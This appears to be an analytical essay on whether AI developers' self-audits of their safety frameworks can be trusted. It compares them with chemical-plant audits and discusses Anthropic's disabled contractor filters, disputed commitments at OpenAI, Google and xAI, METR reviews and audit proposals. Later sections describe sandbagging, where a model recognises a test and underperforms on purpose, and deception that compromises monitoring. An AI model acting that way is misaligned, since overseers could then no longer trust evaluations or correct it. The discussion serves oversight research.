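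To find out whether anyone had exploited the security gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from people employed to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the testers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that they found no clearly malicious use, though a handful of conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

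The result is reassuring, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 detects dangerous conversations, because people did not read the ones it left unflagged.

Anthropic had published its previous Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off, so the fault was a missed finding. Someone could have detected it without any deep judgement about AI, by using a contractor's account to send a request that the classifiers should block and checking whether they blocked it.

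The August report also described an incident from April 2026, in which contractors at a data-labelling firm gained access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. The access had been open for several weeks when an outsider told Anthropic about it, and Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes.

According to Clubic, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible". It also concluded that similar problems it had not yet found were now more likely to exist. This response was candid, and Anthropic's policy encouraged it by requiring Risk Reports to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in earlier reports. Readers still had to rely on the company to find and report the fault.

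Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review another part of its *Risk Report* (2026), on the risk that the company's models might act against their developers' intentions. It gave the model access to internal messages, confidential documents and source code. The review took 24 minutes and identified no claims as knowingly false, but it criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported, because a system for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. The report's contents list indicates that Mythos 5 was one of the two main models under assessment. Because the model was checking a report about itself, its approval is weak evidence of safety, though its criticism may be useful.

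### Disputes over what a commitment means

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, monitors whether AI companies follow their published policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* summarises several of the group's allegations and the companies' replies.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. OpenAI announced at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

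OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had intended to require the misalignment safeguards only if a model could also work on its own over long periods, and it has no robust way of testing for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and concluded that its wording was clear.

OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, but its interpretation makes the need for a safeguard depend on an ability that the company can't measure well. Outsiders can hold a company only to what it published, and there was no independent body to decide whose reading was correct before the model went on sale. To its credit, OpenAI pointed out the possible discrepancy in its own report.

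Google faced a similar complaint that month over an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations whenever an update brings "a material increase in performance".

When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

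That suspicion is an inference from the timing. The gap between the two test scores may also exaggerate the change, because Deep Think uses more computing power per question than the ordinary model. If Google ran the additional evaluations, it may have kept its commitment. But Google did not show the evaluations to the people who asked, so they could not tell whether the tests were adequate or even covered the right model.

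The complaint against xAI was easier to check because the company had set a numerical limit. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may matter more in a model that can act on a user's computer. Outsiders could still see from the published score that the model exceeded the limit, which they could not have done if the framework had only banned "unacceptable" dishonesty.

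### When has AI research sped up enough?

In a dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, the outside reviewers saw the company's confidential data. Anthropic considers the threshold met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company sees or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate. The second case also requires that AI's own contribution to research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

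The policy explains doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before, and each unit becomes three times as effective, for a ninefold increase overall. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so an 81-fold increase in one year would be double the normal rate.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators suggested a less than twofold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then.

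According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that the figures in the confidential version implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be an increase of 9^1.97, or about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. Probably no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

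METR also published a broader analysis that day, based on interviews with staff and on internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two, and that AI was an important reason.

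Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and it updated its assessment in its filings for investors. On November 2 it acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

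The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other a trend. But they leave it unclear whether an outside review is now required, because that requirement applies to reports on "highly capable" models and Anthropic could argue that it does not have one yet. In the November filing, the company wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

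### The terms of outside review

METR could challenge Anthropic's assessment only because Anthropic let it see the data. The conditions of this access have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but changed none of their conclusions.

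Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions. Some of it did. METR could not publish material that included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its decision five days later. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

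McCandlish's second reason is serious, because publishing the evidence could increase the risk that the threshold is supposed to limit. But withholding the evidence means that the public has to trust METR instead of checking for itself, so METR's independence matters a great deal. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, but they give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could refuse access next time.

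In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. With this kind of access, a reviewer could look for problems that a Risk Report leaves out. A reviewer who saw only the report would have had little chance of discovering that the contractors' filters were off.

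### Changing the commitment

A developer can also change a commitment that it cannot keep. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported four cases in which it had not met the policy's full requirements. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It had replaced some of the specified test tasks without changing the policy. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and one group of tests was not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required.

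Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it began to track the missing techniques systematically. In response to the late evaluations, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that rushing makes the tests worse. The explanation is reasonable, and the company announced the change openly. But with the longer interval, a set of evaluations that had missed its deadline by three days would have met it with almost three months to spare.

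Bigger changes are harder for outsiders to follow. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* alleged that it had broken the promise. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined the capabilities that would call for the fourth level. Obsolete responded that the original promise had also covered specific tests for warning signs. A comparison document on Anthropic's website discussed the change, but the main list of revisions omitted it.

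In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It argued that if one careful developer paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn similar pledges.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave another reason. According to Gallagher, he said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting one could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

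If he is right about the pressure, a weaker commitment might lead to more honest assessments, because a company loses less by admitting that it has reached a threshold. Nine months after dropping the commitment to pause, Anthropic did announce that it had met its research threshold. But an honest admission is less useful if the company doesn't have to do much about it.

### What the law requires

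As of December 2026, laws in the United States and Europe require some developers to have a safety framework, but they mostly don't require anyone outside the company to check that it follows its framework.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish and follow a framework. Gallagher points out that these laws leave companies to verify their own compliance.

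Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do this.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to assess at least once a year whether they have followed their frameworks, and to record any departures and the reasons for them. The developers therefore audit themselves, as chemical plants do under OSHA's rule.

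Another problem is which document the auditors will use. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Anthropic says in its main policy that it handles such legal requirements in separate documents so that the policy can focus on the measures the company considers most important. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the main policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. She expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance framework would probably find the company compliant.

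## How well does the comparison between chemical plants and AI developers hold?

Chemical plants and AI developers both check their own compliance with safety rules that leave them a lot of discretion. The comparison works best for factual questions, such as whether a safeguard is switched on, and for what managers do with bad news. It works less well for judgements about what a model can do, because AI has nothing like the engineering codes that settle many questions about a relief valve.

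### Who makes the comparison

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, come closest to comparing AI with process safety. They argue that regulators should require each company to identify its own risks, write a plan to control them and keep the plan up to date, because AI changes too fast and has too many uses for regulators to prescribe particular designs. They call this management-based regulation, and their examples include food safety, accident prevention and chemical facility security. Coglianese and Lazer had analysed the approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), with chemical accidents as one of three case studies.

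The PSM standard fits this description because it requires hazard analyses, written procedures and audits. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which toxic air pollution and foodborne illness declined under such rules, but they add that good results are never guaranteed. They would also let regulators or outside auditors examine a company's plans.

Other authors mostly draw on industries other than chemicals. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite reviews in finance, nuclear power, aviation, and oil and gas. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, draw lessons from food safety, aviation and financial auditing, among others. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists planned audits and inspections among the tools from biosafety and nuclear safety that could be applied to AI. *A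 Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argued that AI developers had so far applied few of the principles that such industries have refined over decades.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, focus more on how organisations handle warnings. They mention Bhopal but take most of their examples from elsewhere. In one, risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that showed how badly rising interest rates would hurt the bank, and responded by changing their model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later after selling bonds at a loss. TÜV SÜD's auditors allegedly did something similar at Brumadinho when the dam failed their test. Kroll and colleagues chose organisations that had already failed, so their examples can't show how often such conduct ends in disaster.

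These authors compare industries in general terms. The more detailed comparison below, including how the kinds of audit failure match and the effect of each difference, is an inference from the evidence about each industry.

### The four kinds of failure

| Failure | At a chemical plant | Equivalent at an AI developer | Evidence at AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | BP's auditors did not report some faults at Whiting and Toledo that probably already existed | A safeguard is off, and the company's risk report does not mention it | Observed: Anthropic's contractor filters |
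| Under-rated finding | BP's auditors rated some apparent violations as Priority 2 | The company judges that it is below a threshold it has already crossed | Disputed: Anthropic's assessment of AI research in August 2026 |
| Uncorrected finding | Inspections at Carson were overdue in one audit after another | Staff report a weak safeguard, and nobody repairs it | Possible case: repeated failures to keep certain data out of Anthropic's training |
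| Premature closure | DuPont closed its ventilation action before anyone had done a test | The company marks a safeguard as repaired without testing it | Conceivable |

Anthropic's contractor filters are the closest match. As with an overdue relief valve, someone could have found the fault with a simple check.

The under-rating case is weaker. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for automating AI research, but it based this partly on what it expected from future models, so its August rating may still have been right. When BP's auditors put a violation in the wrong category, a reviewer could at least compare the finding with a law or a company standard.

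Anthropic's data problem is also hard to classify. Repeated failures suggest that earlier repairs did not remove the cause, so a finding may have gone uncorrected or been closed too early. Public accounts don't show whether an earlier review had recorded the problem or set a deadline for correcting it.

Outsiders know how DuPont closed its ventilation action only because the CSB examined the plant's records after a fatal release. AI developers don't have to publish their lists of open and closed actions, so the lack of an equally clear case in AI is poor evidence that developers close actions properly.

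Outsiders can see some lapses without learning much about a company's audits. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Without xAI's internal records, nobody can tell whether its staff overlooked the commitment or knew about it and released the model anyway. It is similarly unclear from OSHA's refinery citations whether auditors had missed a fault or managers had ignored it.

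### Companies that can rewrite their own rules

A refinery that keeps failing to inspect its vessels on time cannot delete the requirement from the PSM standard, whereas an AI developer can change its own framework, and readers may not notice. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and compared the changes with the companies' own accounts of them, such as changelogs and announcements.

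In their accounts of revisions to their frameworks, the companies identified only 36% of material changes individually. They covered another 34% in general terms, such as by mentioning a whole class of commitments, and left out the other 30%. The old versions are public, so a patient reader could find every change by comparing them with the new ones. The figures don't show how many changes weakened a commitment. The European Union and California both regulate how developers revise their frameworks, but Zhu found that neither requires companies to identify each change in their accounts.

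The PSM standard leaves many details to the employer, such as Cherry Point's test intervals for relief valves and DuPont's settings for gas alarms, so chemical plants differ less from AI developers than they first appear to. But an OSHA inspector can object that a plant's choice falls short of good engineering practice, whereas an auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its framework has no outside standard to apply.

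This difference makes self-audits less reliable at AI developers. An auditor could reduce the problem by checking each decision against the version of the framework in force when it was made, and by listing every commitment the company had changed since the last audit. Being free to revise the framework also lets a developer replace a test that turns out to be useless without waiting decades for a regulator to act.

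### Tests without settled codes

An auditor at a refinery can compare a vessel's inspection interval with an industry code. AI developers have far fewer shared standards to check against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that their frameworks differ in how they define risk levels, how often they require evaluations, and how large a safety margin they leave below a threshold.

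It is also hard to know what a test measures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the example of a test on pathogens, which might measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or only whether it knows general microbiology. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result, and a model may answer the same question differently the next time.

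The lack of codes mainly makes under-rating easier. If a company rates a model just below a threshold, an auditor may suspect that the test was too easy but have no accepted standard against which to prove it. Homewood and colleagues warn that vague commitments could turn a compliance review into a box-ticking exercise. They suggest replacing optional wording with "if-then" commitments. For example, a company that says it "may" consult outside experts could instead specify when it must.

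Settled codes can be wrong, as was the corrosion chart behind the Anacortes explosion. Even then, everyone can check the same code and eventually correct it.

### Systems that change quickly and may recognise a test

A pressure vessel usually corrodes over years, so an audit every three years has a reasonable chance of catching neglect. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that developers release major models about every 110 days. At that rate, developers would release about ten major models between three-yearly audits.

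A system can also change while the model stays the same. A developer may connect the model to a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues therefore warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

Plants can also change between audits, as Texas City did when contractors moved trailers next to a dangerous unit, and some things at an AI developer change slowly. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, followed by findings about access controls and monitoring, and then findings about who makes decisions. An annual audit might be enough for a company's approval process but not for its filters.

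AI developers can test their filters more easily than chemical plants can test their relief valves. Testing a valve usually means removing it, but a developer could have a program send a forbidden request through every platform each hour and raise an alarm if the filters let it through. This check would probably have caught Anthropic's fault within a day of its start.

Developers can also check far more than a sample, as Anthropic did when it had a model read all its contractors' conversations. This removed the effect of an auditor's choice of conversations, though the result still depended on the model's judgement.

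Unlike a relief valve, an AI model might recognise a test and deliberately perform badly so that it appears to be below a safety threshold, which researchers call sandbagging. The factories in Gujarat could run cleaner on the day of an audit, but people had to arrange it. With a capable model, auditors might get a false result even if everyone at the company were honest.

Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to a model's internal workings so they can look for sandbagging. Auditors should also keep their test questions private and stop companies from training models on them. These measures should help, but test results are still clearly less certain for AI than for ordinary equipment.

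### Inspectors and penalties

OSHA can enter a chemical plant, demand its audit report and issue a citation. Regulators' powers over AI developers are new, and in most places no outsider has to verify that a developer follows its own safety framework. Short and Toffel found that self-policing tends to work better under close supervision, so this lighter oversight weakens developers' incentive to audit themselves honestly.

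SB 1047, the California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, relied on developers to assess and report their own risks. Critics thought this could lead to superficial compliance, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article that compares AI rules with those of the industrial revolution.

The small number of developers makes oversight easier, however. OSHA can fully inspect only a few of the plants under the PSM standard each year, but only about a dozen companies have published AI safety frameworks. If each inspection took 1,000 hours, like OSHA's refinery inspections, about six full-time inspectors could inspect all twelve every year. AI inspections might take several times longer, but a regulator could still cover the whole industry.

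### Outside reviews of compliance

Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent party check whether a developer follows its framework, which they separate from whether the framework is good enough. The proposal mainly addresses missed findings, because an outsider may notice what employees have stopped noticing, and staff sometimes tell a reviewer things they have not told senior managers.

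The value of such a review depends on its design. In the minimal version, one of the four largest accounting firms would read documents such as published policies and organisation charts. The company would disclose only that a review had happened, and would not delay any release because of it. In the most comprehensive version, accountants and AI specialists would also interview staff and examine monitoring systems and code every 12 months. The company would publish a summary and delay certain steps until it complied in key areas.

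The minimal review would almost certainly have missed the contractors' filters, because an organisation chart would not show the fault. The comprehensive review might have found it if the reviewers had tested that platform. Under either review, the developer would choose and pay the reviewer, an arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers have a reason to please large clients, but also a reputation to protect.

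They also expect some employees to censor themselves. An employee may fear retaliation or, like a plant auditor, worry about creating evidence for a lawsuit. Anonymous interviews and whistleblower protection would probably help. Another suggestion, paying bonuses for compliance, is riskier because it could reward managers for arguing auditors out of their findings, as tying pay to audit scores can at chemical plants.

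### Auditors who report to the board

Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit department that reports directly to the board instead of to the managers it audits. Its head would be an employee, but outside specialists could do some or all of the work. The auditors would have wide access to internal information and could examine the models, the systems around them and senior managers' decisions.

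This proposal addresses a problem at both BP and Esso, where bad news got lost before it reached the top. A board that received a list of open findings, with dates, could at least ask why one was overdue.

Such a department might also catch problems that would otherwise be missed. Gomez and colleagues want its auditors to test controls in live operation, including whether logs record the right activity. This kind of test could have revealed the faulty setting at Anthropic, because the setting had also stopped the logging.

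But BP already had an internal audit department, which repeatedly criticised the company for leaving safety actions unfinished, and the problem continued. Better reporting would not have been enough unless managers acted on it. Brundage and colleagues also think an internal department alone is too dependent on the company to reassure outsiders.

### Grading what an audit can detect

A clean report can mean that a company is safe or that the auditors did not look very hard. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

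| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually weeks, with limited private information about one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Practices that differ from the documents, undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months, with internal records, interviews and deeper access to systems | Sloppy practices, selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
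| 3 | Several years, with access to all models and relevant decisions | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous, with several teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

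The cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable immediately, and expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if companies and governments invested soon. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's recent work at Anthropic, which used staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data, has some features of level 2.

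The levels mainly address false confidence rather than any single kind of audit failure. Brundage and colleagues consider it a common mistake to audit a company's best-known product and assume that the rest is equally safe. Anthropic's filters worked on its main services but were off for contractors, so a level 1 audit of the public product could have been accurate and still missed the fault. By the same standard, BP's one-week audits of Texas City deserved only limited confidence.

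Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that could gain business from more auditing, such as Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and the testing company UL Solutions. That is a reason for caution about the paper's case for more audits, but not about its account of what a short audit can miss.

### The industry's position and its objections

In its August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, accepted that outsiders can confirm a company's test results, try different tests and supply missing expertise. But it wrote that such assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes, and described them as something developers arrange when they judge them useful. The report does not cover wider AI audits or compliance with regulations, and it came out before two of the three proposals, so it is not a direct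 reply to them.

The main conflict is over how much access auditors should have. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access and to draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses it without a good reason. The Forum weakens its case for limited access by acknowledging in its own report that documents describe how safeguards should work and may not show how they perform in practice. Auditors also can't ask for information about a platform they don't know exists.

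AI developers' concern about secrecy is still reasonable. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and making them read sensitive documents in a supervised room. Chemical plants must share trade secrets with their auditors too, but the theft of a powerful model could harm many people outside the company, so AI developers have a stronger case for tight controls.

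Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, although Homewood and colleagues warn that small companies may struggle to pay. A level 2 audit would cost at least as much as California's maximum fine for a single violation, so the fine alone gives a developer little financial reason to commission one. Developers might have a better reason if insurers or large customers demanded an audit.

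The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms highly on compliance work but low on AI expertise, and find the reverse for specialist evaluators such as METR, so they suggest the two work together. Many AI experts also own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other experts take part if they disclosed their shares. Excluding every shareholder, they reason, could leave too few people who understand the models.
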